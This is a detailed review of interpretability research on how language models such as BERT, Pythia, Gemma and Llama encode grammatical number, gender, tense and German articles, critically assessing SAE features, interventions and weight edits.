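Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the subject's number in BERT's representations using eight directions out of 768. They tested the verb form in sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy". BERT's output was correct in 91.7% of cases before the intervention and wrong in 84.6% after they changed every token in layer 8. When they changed only the subject's token, it was still correct in 57.5% of cases, because some sentences contain a second cue. In "The author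 that admires the teachers", for example, the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. In sentences without such a cue, changing only the subject's token in any one of layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero.

These effects were much larger than those of earlier interventions. They were also specific, since the same change did not make BERT worse at predicting words other than nouns and verbs, while a change along eight random directions raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, about 53-fold. However, the main results come from $\alpha = 5$, which moves the vector to the opposite side at four times its original distance, a position that ordinary sentences would rarely produce. The experiment therefore shows that BERT uses these directions to determine number, but it is weaker evidence that they determine the verb's form at normal strength.

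Directions found by training may also fit only the sentences used to find them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work on syntax for not adequately checking whether mechanisms found by trained methods hold on other kinds of text.

### What it takes for a feature to mean "plural"

SAEs let researchers look for named features in the computation that produces agreement. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced sparse feature circuits, graphs that link SAE features from the input to the output, and applied them to agreement. Testing every feature in full takes a lot of computation, so they estimated effects from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change.

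In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) built on this work using Pythia-70m, the smallest Pythia model, which has six layers. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention and MLP layer, and on the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. These SAEs reproduced 80–90% of the variance in nearly all parts of the model. SAEs trained on an untrained copy of Pythia did about as well, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features are meaningful.

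Solinsky and Pakhomov take a behaviourist view of meaning. A language model has no senses with which to connect a symbol to things in the world, but a researcher can observe which prompts activate a feature and how the output changes when someone alters it. Saying that a feature means "plural noun" therefore makes two causal claims, that a plural subject raises the feature and that lowering the feature on a plural subject makes singular verbs more likely. Many features in Pythia satisfy only the first claim, because they mark plural nouns but altering them does not affect the verb. One feature in the fifth MLP layer appears to satisfy the second, since adding it to the last token strongly promotes plural verbs. But in ordinary sentences with a relative clause, its strength follows the noun inside the clause, so Pythia does not use it to choose the main verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude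 that, in normal operation, a feature must also take one range of values where it should be on and a separate range where it should be off.

This demanding standard rules out labels based only on top examples. It also ties a feature's meaning to one behaviour and one set of prompts. A feature that meets the standard for "plural" in sentences about people may not play that role in sentences about furniture.

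To measure the separation, Solinsky and Pakhomov use Cliff's delta, which compares random pairs of feature values, $b_p$ from plural and $b_s$ from singular prompts:

$$\delta = P(b_p > b_s) - P(b_p < b_s)$$

Delta equals 1 if every plural value exceeds every singular one. Features had to reach at least 0.7 in either direction. Without ties, this means the plural value is higher (or lower) in at least 85% of plural-singular pairs, so the filter admits features whose ranges overlap. A feature can also have a delta of 1 and still take more than two values, as the graded unit A in the first section's invented table would.

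Measuring the verb was harder. The pair "is" and "are" is not enough, because these words also introduce the progressive ("is running"), and a feature for that construction would look like a number feature. The final measure, $B$, combines 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens. For each verb it takes the logarithm of the singular form's probability divided by the plural form's, and it gives less weight to verbs that are unlikely in the context. The effect of a feature is the share of the normal difference in $B$ that it accounts for:

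$$\text{strength} = \frac{B(\text{plural prompt, feature at its singular value}) - B(\text{plural prompt})}{B(\text{singular prompt}) - B(\text{plural prompt})}$$

A strength of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the model now responds to the plural prompt as it does to the singular one. A second score measures the effect of the reverse swap. Both swaps use values from real sentences, so they avoid the exaggerated activations of the BERT experiment.

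### From "keys" to "are"

Pythia starts encoding number at the noun's own token, before any attention is applied. It uses several plural features. One is strongest on people and organisations ("workers", "children", "governments"), another mostly on objects ("lamps", "locks", "boxes"), and a third on words to do with art, religion and learning ("poems", "monks", "scholars"). "Keys" would presumably activate the one for objects. These features don't depend only on a final -s, since "men", "people" and "children" also rank high.

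From there the information reaches the last token by two routes. In the first, an attention head copies it directly from "keys" to "cabinet". The second passes through "to", the token right after the subject. At that token, a feature active for singular subjects and another active for plural subjects have opposing effects on feature 429 in the fifth attention layer, which promotes plural verbs. The singular feature normally suppresses feature 429. A plural subject weakens the singular feature, so feature 429 becomes more active. If the verb directly follows its subject, neither route is necessary because the noun's vector already contains its number. This fits the two mechanisms Finlayson and colleagues had inferred for GPT-2.

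At the end of the route, the most important step is suppressing a feature that favours singular verbs by default, which matters more than promoting plural verbs directly. The rule closest to Pythia's computation is therefore "singular verb, unless a plural feature is active". Linguists call such an encoding privative, meaning that the singular is represented by the absence of a plural mark.

To test whether larger models do the same, Solinsky and Pakhomov examined the token vectors of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, which have about 2 and 8 billion parameters. Each model had one plural feature that dominated in all three sentence types. The table gives the strengths of these features and of the strongest plural feature in Pythia.

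| Model | Sentence type | Plural feature lowered | Plural feature raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70m | Across a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70m | Within a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Across a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Within a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
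| Llama-3.1-8b | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Across a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Within a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural works much better than adding it. A privative encoding would explain this if a plural noun needs several features together. In Llama, adding the plural works better, so the privative reading there depends on the search having found only one singular feature, with a strength of 0.32.

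The SAE may contribute to the absence of a singular feature. Its feature strengths are meant to be zero or positive, and its fixed offset can absorb whatever is typical of nouns. If most nouns are singular, the SAE can treat singular as the baseline and use features only for plurals, even if the network's own encoding is symmetrical. In the earlier GPT-2 results, Finlayson and colleagues found a larger margin for the right verb after plural subjects in every structure, and suggested that the plural verb, rather than the singular, is the default.

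The gradient estimates were an unreliable substitute for full interventions. They identified three plural features on one set of sentences but only one on another, where full interventions showed that the other two also had strong effects. In Gemma and Llama the estimates missed important features, so Solinsky and Pakhomov had to test every feature individually, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama. They did this only for the token vectors, so the routes are known only for Pythia.

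### Attraction errors

A rule about the subject's number should give the same answer whatever other nouns are in the sentence. But Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 preferred the right verb by a smaller margin when another noun, the attractor, differed from the subject in number, even with the subject's number held constant. The effect was most lopsided when the attractor came first, as in "The friends that the lawyer likes", where "lawyer" is the subject of "likes". A plural noun at the start greatly reduced the margin for a singular subject and greatly increased it for a plural one.

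Solinsky and Pakhomov found the same pattern in Pythia and traced much of it to feature 429. When the first noun is plural, the model copies this feature to every token of the relative clause that follows, presumably because the main verb might come after any of them. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb has to agree with "minister", but the "minister" token also carries the plural signal meant for the main verb. Removing feature 429 from that token strengthened the model's preference for a singular verb and eliminated much of the distraction.

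This result is useful to an auditor because it explains an error and predicts which sentences will produce it. Both nouns influence the verb, the subject usually more strongly, so the correct description is closer to a weighted sum than to the grammar-book rule. The next verb may therefore not be plural even when feature 429 is on.

### One signal for English and Spanish

If the number signal is abstract, it should work in more than one language. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, tested this in Gemma 2B, an earlier model than the one above. They replaced one component's output at a time with its output from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite number, and observed which replacements changed the model's verb prediction. In both English and Spanish, the largest effect came from the same attention head in layer 13. Its outputs for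 singular and plural subjects separate along a single direction.

A neuron in the MLP of the same layer reads this direction. It is positive after plural subjects, when it promotes "are" and "were", and negative after singular subjects, when it promotes "is" and "has". So by the time number information reaches the verb, singular is an active signal and not just the absence of plural. Both descriptions can be right because they apply to different stages of the computation. The neuron does not separate singular from plural perfectly, since when negative it also promotes the plural verbs "continúan" (Spanish) and "sembrano" (Italian).

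Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the direction found on English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones. This changed the model's average preference from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction changed it from plural to singular. The most likely words other than verbs stayed mostly the same. In Gemma 2 2B, where a different head has this function, the intervention weakened the preference in both cases but reversed it only for plural subjects. For both models, they used separate sentences to choose an intervention size that would work, so the reversals show that the two languages share the direction but give little information about its normal strength.

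Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison from two related European languages to 29 languages and five model families. For each language, they scored every attention head by how far it restored the right verb ending, and correlated the scores between languages. The 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject relied on similar heads. The four without such changes were less similar, and English came closer to the 24 in the third person singular, the only case where its verbs take an ending.

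The study used only conjugation-table prompts ("Conjugation of the verb … in present tense:" and a pronoun) that the model completed correctly, so it did not test attractors. The main comparison also ignores the sign of each head's effect, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another would count as shared.

### Where "subject plural, so plural verb" runs out

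Singular and plural are well separated in these models' activations, but none of the experiments shows that the models encode number as just two values. The interventions swap, reflect or shift activations, which preserves the differences between individual nouns. None of them reduces the number signal to two values to check whether the model still chooses the same verb forms.

The word "subject" is a bigger gap in the rule. Solinsky and Pakhomov can read "plural" from features, but not what makes an attention head pick out the subject, which is the hard part of agreement in "The keys to the cabinet are". A head finds its target by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, and they also trained SAEs on these. For one important head, they removed each of the 1,024 features in turn from the query vector. About 11.0% of the removals more than halved the link between the plural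 noun and the plural verb, but so did 11.6% of removals along random directions, so these features don't explain how the head finds the subject.

The same gap exists for coordinated subjects. In "The key and the cabinet are", both nouns are singular, so the plural features on the noun tokens should be off and Pythia would default to "is". To produce "are", the model has to derive the plural from "and" at a later point. The constructed sentences in these studies contain no coordinated subjects, so they don't show whether the same features are involved. Words such as "deer" raise a similar problem, because only the context ("one deer", "two deer") shows their number.

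Collective nouns such as "group" allow both singular and plural verbs. If the model's probabilities match speakers' usage, its plural signal should take an intermediate value for these nouns or vary with the context. None of these studies examines collective nouns separately.

Even for ordinary nouns, it is hard to say how much of the behaviour the features explain. When a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, the strengths of Pythia's eight plural features add up to 3.6, but separate shares of one effect could add up to at most 1. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs have split a single feature into near-copies. They also found the circuit for their longest sentences, which had 11 tokens, too complex to draw.

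## Grammatical features shared across languages

In Gemma 2B, the same direction encodes the subject's number in English and Spanish, but this result covers only two languages and one grammatical property. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that represent number, gender, tense and similar properties in up to 23 languages. They compared two 8-billion-parameter models. Llama-3-8B was trained on text that is over 90% English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages.

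Testing a feature in other languages can help rule out the possibility that it responds only to one word. If a feature that is active on "were" is also active on the French "étaient" and the German "waren", it can't depend on one spelling.

### How attribution patching finds candidates

Brinkmann and colleagues used Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences in which every word is annotated for grammar. For each language and grammatical property, they trained a probe on activations from layer 16, the middle of the network. Each probe took as input the sum of the activation vectors of all tokens in a sentence, so it could predict whether the sentence contained a past-tense verb, for example, but not which word was the verb.

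They also trained an SAE on the same layer, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text. Setting the layer's activations to zero makes Llama's predictions worse. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction instead avoided 93% of that decline in English and French, 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese, so the features describe Turkish and Chinese less completely.

The next step was to find the features on which each probe relied. Activation patching replaces one activation at a time, as in Finlayson and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, and requires a separate run of the network for every feature. Attribution patching, a gradient estimate like the one that Solinsky and Pakhomov used for Pythia, covers all features together. It multiplies the slope of a chosen output $m$ with respect to each activation $a$ by the change in that activation:

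$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}} \big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the activation on the original input, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the activation on a reference input that lacks the property. If a feature has activation 3 on a past-tense sentence and 0 on the reference, and $m$ rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the estimated effect of replacing 3 with 0 is 0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2. The estimate is accurate only if the slope is constant between the two values, so Brinkmann and colleagues measured the slope at ten points between them.

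In this experiment, though, the slope cannot vary, because $m$ is the probe's score, which is a weighted sum of the activations. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the vector of the probe's weights and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the slope is $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$. The estimate is therefore exact, but it only measures how far a feature points in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$. The later layers, which turn the activations into a next word, do not affect it.

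For each probe, Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 most influential features, since a small number of features accounted for most of the effect. They called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for the same property in at least two languages. This threshold is low, since a feature shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would meet it. Many features were shared by far more languages, and feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

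The top sets of different languages overlapped by up to 50%, which for two sets of 32 means about 21 shared features. Two random sets of that size from a dictionary of about 33,000 features would rarely share even one. The overlap was largely the same in Llama and Aya, so a model apparently does not need a balanced mix of languages to develop shared features.

### Removing the shared features

When Brinkmann and colleagues removed all multilingual features from Llama's activations, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%. They describe this as near chance, which would be 50% if half the sentences had the property. Some drop was inevitable, because they had selected these features for their influence on the probes. But removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered accuracy almost as far, to 64%, so most of what the probes used was in a small set of features shared by many languages.

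Brinkmann and colleagues found that some features with a strong effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on the text the model generated, so the removal test isn't strong evidence that these features cause grammatical behaviour.

The features are also less specific than their labels. On average, the multilingual features for two different values, such as past tense and plural number, overlapped by 13.9%. The overlap was 40.6% for singular number and masculine gender, probably because many languages express both in one word, such as the French pronoun "il". A feature from the "singular" set may represent "masculine singular", and a rule based on it would then miss feminine nouns.

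### Changing a translation with one feature

Brinkmann and colleagues then tested the model's own output by having it translate between English, French, German and Turkish. They tried to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, leaving out gender for Turkish, which does not mark it. For each property, they chose by hand one multilingual feature whose activations were easy to interpret. Each time the model generated a new token, they set that feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation, but only at the last token.

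They gave the translations with and without the intervention to the unmodified model and classified both with the probes. An intervention succeeded if it flipped the label for the chosen property, and it was selective if all other labels stayed the same. In tests with 64 examples per setting, intervening on a single feature often flipped the chosen property, but for some properties it often failed. Changes to other properties were generally very rare.

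By this definition, however, an attempt that changes nothing also counts as selective, so low interference is meaningful only for the properties that the intervention did change. On more natural sentences from a translation benchmark, some attempts failed and others produced degenerate text, and Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the strength separately for each property and language. As in the BERT experiment, which used exaggerated activations, the effect at normal strength is uncertain.

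The gender test also can't show whether the feature represents grammatical gender or a person's sex, because the two coincide in its sentences, which are about named people (such as "When Sarah was at the park", followed by "she"). Words like "sun", which is feminine in German ("die Sonne") and masculine in French ("le soleil"), would show whether the feature follows grammar or meaning. The probes are better evidence on this point because they work on ordinary text, where many gendered words refer to things.

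### LinguaLens and its counterfactual sentences

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, covered many more phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, ranging from the past tense to politeness. For each one they created 50 sentences that contain it and 50 counterfactual versions that do not, changing as little as possible. To remove the passive, for example, they would replace "is eaten" with "eats". They ran both versions through Llama-3.1-8B and counted an SAE feature as on if its activation was at or above its median. They then computed two probabilities for each feature:

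$$\mathrm{PS} = P(\text{on with} \mid \text{off without}), \qquad \mathrm{PN} = P(\text{off without} \mid \text{on with})$$

Each pair contains two versions of a sentence, one with the grammatical phenomenon and one without it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) measures how often adding the phenomenon turns the feature on. The probability of necessity (PN) measures how often removing it turns the feature off. Suppose that in 50 pairs, the feature is on only in the version with the phenomenon 36 times, on in both versions 4 times, off in both 9 times, and on only in the version without it once. The feature is off without the phenomenon in 45 pairs, and adding the phenomenon turns it on in 36 of them, so PS is 80%. The feature is on with the phenomenon in 40 pairs, and removing the phenomenon turns it off in 36 of them, so PN is 90%. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, 85%.

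The features for English morphology had the lowest average score, 0.75, compared with 0.82 for syntax, 0.78 for meaning and 0.79 for language use. Morphology was also lowest in Chinese, at 0.64. We would expect word forms to score highest if grammar were the most switch-like part of language. All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because Jing and colleagues used the same 50 pairs to select the best features and to score them. The scores also don't show that the features have two values, because splitting activations at the median produces two halves whether or not there is a gap between them.

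PS and PN describe how a feature responds to the input. To test its effect on the output, Jing and colleagues set features to 10 or to 0 while Llama generated text, and did the same with random features from the same layer. The effects of single features were hard for people to see, so the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which GPT-4o judged that it had changed in this way.

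| Phenomenon | More prominent, feature at 10 | More prominent, random features at 10 | Less prominent, feature at 0 | Less prominent, random features at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Jing and colleagues' conclusion that all the features they tested have clear causal effects is too strong for the past tense. In 50 trials, removing the past-tense feature weakened the past tense in only two more outputs (four percentage points) than removing random features did. The researchers suggest that other features compensate for the missing one. However, changing up to four simile or politeness features together in the same layer hardly increased the effect, so any compensation may come from other layers.

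Their comparison of Chinese and English also seems to contradict Brinkmann and colleagues. For 24 phenomena that exist in both languages, the features overlapped more for meaning and language use than for morphology and syntax. But only two of the 24 belong to morphology, and Chinese words have no endings for tense or gender, so the two languages have little morphology to share. The overlap may depend on how similar the languages are.

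### Transfer between similar and dissimilar languages

A study from August 2026 supports this explanation without relying on SAEs. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, object to SAEs because they also find "interpretable" features in untrained models and because their features differ between training runs. They instead used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction $\mathbf{a}$ (of length one) from pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". If $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{h}'$ are the activations at the same place in the two sentences, the intervention is:

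$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \big((\mathbf{h}'-\mathbf{h})\cdot\mathbf{a}\big)\,\mathbf{a}$$

This gives the first sentence the second one's value along $\mathbf{a}$ and leaves everything else unchanged. Training adjusts $\mathbf{a}$ until the swap changes the model's prediction from "is" to "are". This method has two advantages over the translation experiment. Its target is the model's next word instead of a probe's label, and the new value comes from a real sentence instead of a multiple of the maximum.

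Boguraev and colleagues learned such directions in one language and applied them in others, using 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They tested number agreement, the choice between "he" and "she" after a name, and sentences like "I know what she saw", where "what" is the object of "saw" but comes before it. In every model, the directions worked across languages significantly better than in two controls, one with unrelated words as the answers and one with the other constructions. For all three constructions, transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax.

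The sentences follow matched templates, so a direction might link translations such as "man" and "uomo" instead of representing a grammatical property. Boguraev and colleagues tested this for agreement and the "what" sentences with new answer words, and the directions still transferred. They could not run this test for gender, and their gender sentences again pair names with pronouns.

Some of what a model represents is specific to one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues, in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found SAE features strongly tied to single languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that such units depend heavily on the writing system. Hindi written in Latin letters was associated with almost entirely different neurons and SAE features from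 Hindi in its own script. These units identify a language and may have nothing to do with number or tense. Still, an auditor who finds a plural feature using Hindi in its own script should check it on romanised Hindi before relying on it.

### A control case with a known grammar

Researchers have to infer which rules a model has learned from a natural language. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this problem by training small transformers on artificial languages whose grammars they had written. One language consists of matched brackets and another of arithmetic expressions. The third is a fragment of English with six parts of speech, ten words for each, and no agreement or inflection. Over 99% of the strings the models generated were grammatical.

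In the English fragment, the SAEs found features that closely match parts of speech, with correlations of 0.985 for adjectives, 0.964 for verbs, 0.999 for adverbs and 0.932 for conjunctions. In this grammar a noun must follow every adjective, so raising the adjective feature should produce more nouns. Menon and colleagues fixed this feature at each of 11 values from its maximum to the negative of that maximum. Neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences changed visibly. The features for verbs, adverbs and conjunctions had no effect either.

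The arithmetic language gave the same result. Its operators come before their arguments, so the model has to track how many expressions are still missing. One feature was active when exactly one expression was missing, with a correlation of 0.972. But when four or eight expressions were missing, the model still produced that many, whatever value Menon and colleagues gave the feature.

These features resemble the invented unit B from the first section, which anyone can read but which nothing downstream uses. The SAE settings may partly explain this. The part-of-speech features came from an SAE that allows up to 128 active features for a vector of 128 numbers, which is hardly sparse, so many other features could carry the same information, for instance by identifying the particular adjective. Large models may behave differently, and Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature did affect the output.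 But the experiment shows that even a near-perfect match with a known grammatical category is not evidence of a causal role.

Menon and colleagues then changed how they trained the SAEs. They took two tokens with similar feature strengths, $\mathbf{l}_1$ and $\mathbf{l}_2$, and added a penalty for the difference between the model's output on a mixture of the two and the same mixture of the separate outputs:

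$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = d\Big(g\big(\lambda \mathbf{l}_1 + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{l}_2\big),\; \lambda g(\mathbf{l}_1) + (1-\lambda) g(\mathbf{l}_2)\Big)$$

Here $g$ is the rest of the network, $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the mean squared difference. The penalty favours features whose changes lead to proportional changes in the output. With the penalty, adjective features made nouns more likely, and verb features made another verb less likely. However, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the mix of words shifted noticeably.

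The method worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. These are the parts of speech that, in this grammar, determine on their own what can come next. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object, which the model needs attention to work out. Attention is highly non-linear, so the penalty steers the SAE away from features that act through it. Agreement with a distant subject also depends on attention, so this kind of training would probably miss the features that matter for it.

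### What sharing adds to a rule

If a feature works in several languages, an auditor can test a rule on a language that wasn't used to find it. If the rule's condition describes a plural feature on English text and also predicts it on Russian text, the condition is much less likely to depend on particular English words or endings. The auditor might also need fewer rules, because the same condition could apply to many languages.

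The "then" part of a rule cannot always be the same across languages. In Standard Arabic, a verb that comes before a plural subject normally stays singular, so "if the subject is plural, the verb is plural" is wrong there even if the model uses the same plural feature as in English. A complete rule would have to include the language and the word order. Brinkmann and colleagues did not look for the parts of the network that combine these with the shared feature.

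The fact that languages share a feature is also no evidence that the feature has two values. Brinkmann and colleagues' SAE features have graded strengths whenever they are active, like those in the first section, and Boguraev and colleagues swap values without binarising them. A single two-valued feature could not fully encode gender in both French and German, because French has two genders and German has three. If a feature is active on feminine words in both languages, a German word on which it is inactive could be either masculine or neuter.

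## German articles as a test of rule against memorised form

A model that always produces the right article may be applying a rule, or it may have stored which article goes with which words. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary text. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, point out that where language is regular, rules and analogy to stored words predict the same output, so rule-like behaviour there is not evidence of a rule. The German words for "the" offer a way to distinguish the two because one form serves several grammatical purposes.

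A German article depends on the noun's gender and on its case, which marks the noun's role in the sentence. In the singular, three genders and four cases make twelve cells, but there are only six forms:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

"Der" is masculine nominative in "der Hund schläft" (the dog sleeps), feminine dative in "mit der Katze" (with the cat) and feminine genitive in "das Futter der Katze" (the cat's food). Linguists call this sharing of forms syncretism.

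A model could choose the article in "der Hund" by working out that "Hund" is masculine and nominative, then selecting the form for that gender and case. Or it could have stored links between forms and contexts, such as "der" with "Hund" before a verb, without representing gender or case. Both methods need memory, because most German nouns have arbitrary genders that must be learned one by one. But a model that has stored the gender of "Hund" can use it in all four cases, whereas a link between "der" and "Hund" doesn't help it produce "dem Hund".

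### What each account predicts

A researcher could alter a model so that it prefers "die" to "der" before masculine nominative nouns, producing the ungrammatical "die Hund". If the model uses a rule, the alteration may work by making it treat masculine nouns as feminine. In that case, the alteration should also affect masculine nouns in the other cases but not feminine nouns. If the model relies on word forms, the alteration should affect "der" wherever it occurs.

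| Cell | Correct article | If masculine becomes feminine | If "der" becomes "die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative | der | die | die |
| Masculine accusative | den | die | den |
| Masculine dative | dem | der | dem |
| Masculine genitive | des | der | des |
| Feminine dative | der | der | die |
| Feminine genitive | der | der | die |

An effect in the first row alone would do little to distinguish a rule from memorised forms. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) count it as a local rule in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, but a separate memorised entry for each cell would also produce it.

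### Editing the weights

Drechsel and colleagues ran this kind of test on six models with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Four (GermanBERT, GBERT, ModernGBERT and EuroBERT) can use the words on both sides of a gap. The other two, GermanGPT-2 and LLaMA, process text from left to right, and the noun that determines the article comes after the gap. The team therefore trained an extra classifier for these two that predicts the article from the positions just after the gap.

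The sentences came from German Wikipedia, with 16,000 to 61,000 for each combination of gender and case, as labelled by an automatic tagger. The team masked the article and computed the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the model's weights, not its activations, once for the correct article ($\nabla^F$) and once for a wrong one ($\nabla^A$). Adding $\nabla^F - \nabla^A$ to the weights therefore makes the wrong article more likely.

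The method, GRADIEND, learns to compress such gradients into a single number $h$ and to rebuild the difference from it:

$$h = \tanh(\mathbf{w}_e \cdot \nabla^A + b_e), \qquad \nabla^F - \nabla^A \approx h\,\mathbf{w}_d + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The vectors $\mathbf{w}_e$, $\mathbf{w}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ have one entry for every weight that the method can change. Each GRADIEND is specific to two cells, for example masculine and feminine nominative. Swapping "der" for "die" should push $h$ to one end of its range, and the reverse swap to the other. In the ten remaining cells the "wrong" article is also the correct one, so the difference is zero and $h$ should stay near 0. To edit the model, the team added the rebuilt direction to its weights $W$:

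$$\widetilde{W} = W + \alpha\,(h\,\mathbf{w}_d + \mathbf{b}_d), \qquad h = \pm 1$$

They trained 19 of these for each model, each for two cells that differ only in gender or only in case. They set the strength $\alpha$ to the value that raised the target article's probability most while preserving at least 99% of the model's score on sentences without articles or third-person pronouns.

In the three German models that use context from both sides of the gap, $h$ correlated with the intended values at 0.81 or above, compared with 0.50 to 0.73 in the other three. However, these bidirectional models also tended to give $h$ the same sign when the same two words were swapped in a different cell. Drechsel and colleagues read this as poor separation between cells. But the training data contained only correct articles for those cells, and these gradients are close to zero when the model is confident,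 so nothing taught the method to distinguish changing "der" to "die" before "Hund" from the same change before a dative "Katze".

### Where the effects spread

The table shows how much the probability of "die" changed, in percentage points, when the team applied the "der" to "die" edit for masculine and feminine nominative. The last column is for control sentences without articles.

| Model | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Control |
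|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| GBERT | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| ModernGBERT | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| EuroBERT | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the edit only changed masculine to feminine, "die" should gain nothing in the feminine dative and genitive. But it gained in both cells in every model, and even the gains that round to zero are statistically significant. This is clearest in ModernGBERT, where the feminine dative moved about two-thirds as much as the intended cell. In EuroBERT, most of the effect stayed in the intended cell.

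If the reverse edit, from "die" to "der", turned feminine into masculine, it should make "der" less likely in the feminine dative and genitive, where "dem" and "des" would replace it. In every model except LLaMA, "der" became more likely there. Other combinations of gender and case did change as a rule would predict. The same edit made "des" more likely in the masculine genitive, as a stronger masculine signal would, though it did so in the neuter genitive too, which shares the form. Drechsel and colleagues describe the pattern as a mixture of structured generalisation and effects tied to the word form.

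The paper tentatively suggests that larger models may memorise less, because LLaMA showed less spillover, but this is hard to conclude from changes of 0.03 points. Relative to the spread of the probabilities, LLaMA's change was slightly larger on the control sentences (0.12) than in the intended cell (0.10).

Changes in probability are also hard to compare across cells, because they depend on how probable the article was before the edit. If an edit adds a small amount $\delta$ to the model's score for one article everywhere, that article's probability $p$ changes by roughly $p(1-p)\,\delta$. The change is therefore almost 50 times as large where the article starts at 5% as where it starts at 0.1%. This may explain why, in GermanBERT, an edit for masculine nominative and genitive raised "des" by 0.14 points in the masculine nominative but by 0.28 in the feminine genitive. Sentences in the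 feminine genitive cell already require a genitive article, so "des" is probably fairly likely there before any edit.

### Overlap among the most affected weights

Drechsel and colleagues then compared the 1,000 largest entries of $\mathbf{w}_d$, ignoring sign, between edits. These entries are individual weights, although their abstract refers to neurons. For each group of edits that exchange the same two words, they report the highest overlap between any two edits. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 75% for "das" and "des" to 90% for "der" and "dem". A control group of four edits among "die", "der", "das" and "dem", each with a different pair of words, reached 39%.

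Some of the high overlaps fit a rule as well as they fit memorised forms. The two edits between "das" and "die", one in the nominative and one in the accusative, overlapped by 76%, but these edits share both a gender change and a pair of words. The control group is more informative because it includes feminine to neuter in the accusative ("die" to "das") and in the dative ("der" to "dem"), which is the same gender change with no word in common. If both edits acted on one gender variable, they should overlap heavily. No two edits in the control group overlapped by more than about 28% in the three German models that use context from both sides of the gap. This is the best evidence in the study that the edits depend more on the words than on gender.

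Drechsel and colleagues conclude that a purely rule-based account is unlikely to suffice and that models memorise the articles "at least to some extent". They acknowledge that their method only finds mechanisms that a single direction of change can express, that the limit on $\alpha$ keeps the effects small, and that the extra classifier may distort the results for GermanGPT-2 and LLaMA. When they checked 20 sentences per cell by hand, the tagger was right in about 83% of them, and in only 70% for the masculine and neuter genitive. They also argue that if models lack a strict rule for a system as small and regular as the articles, they must memorise more complex grammar too. This doesn't follow, because six very frequent words are easy to memorise, and a model may be more likely to learn a rule where there are too many forms to store.

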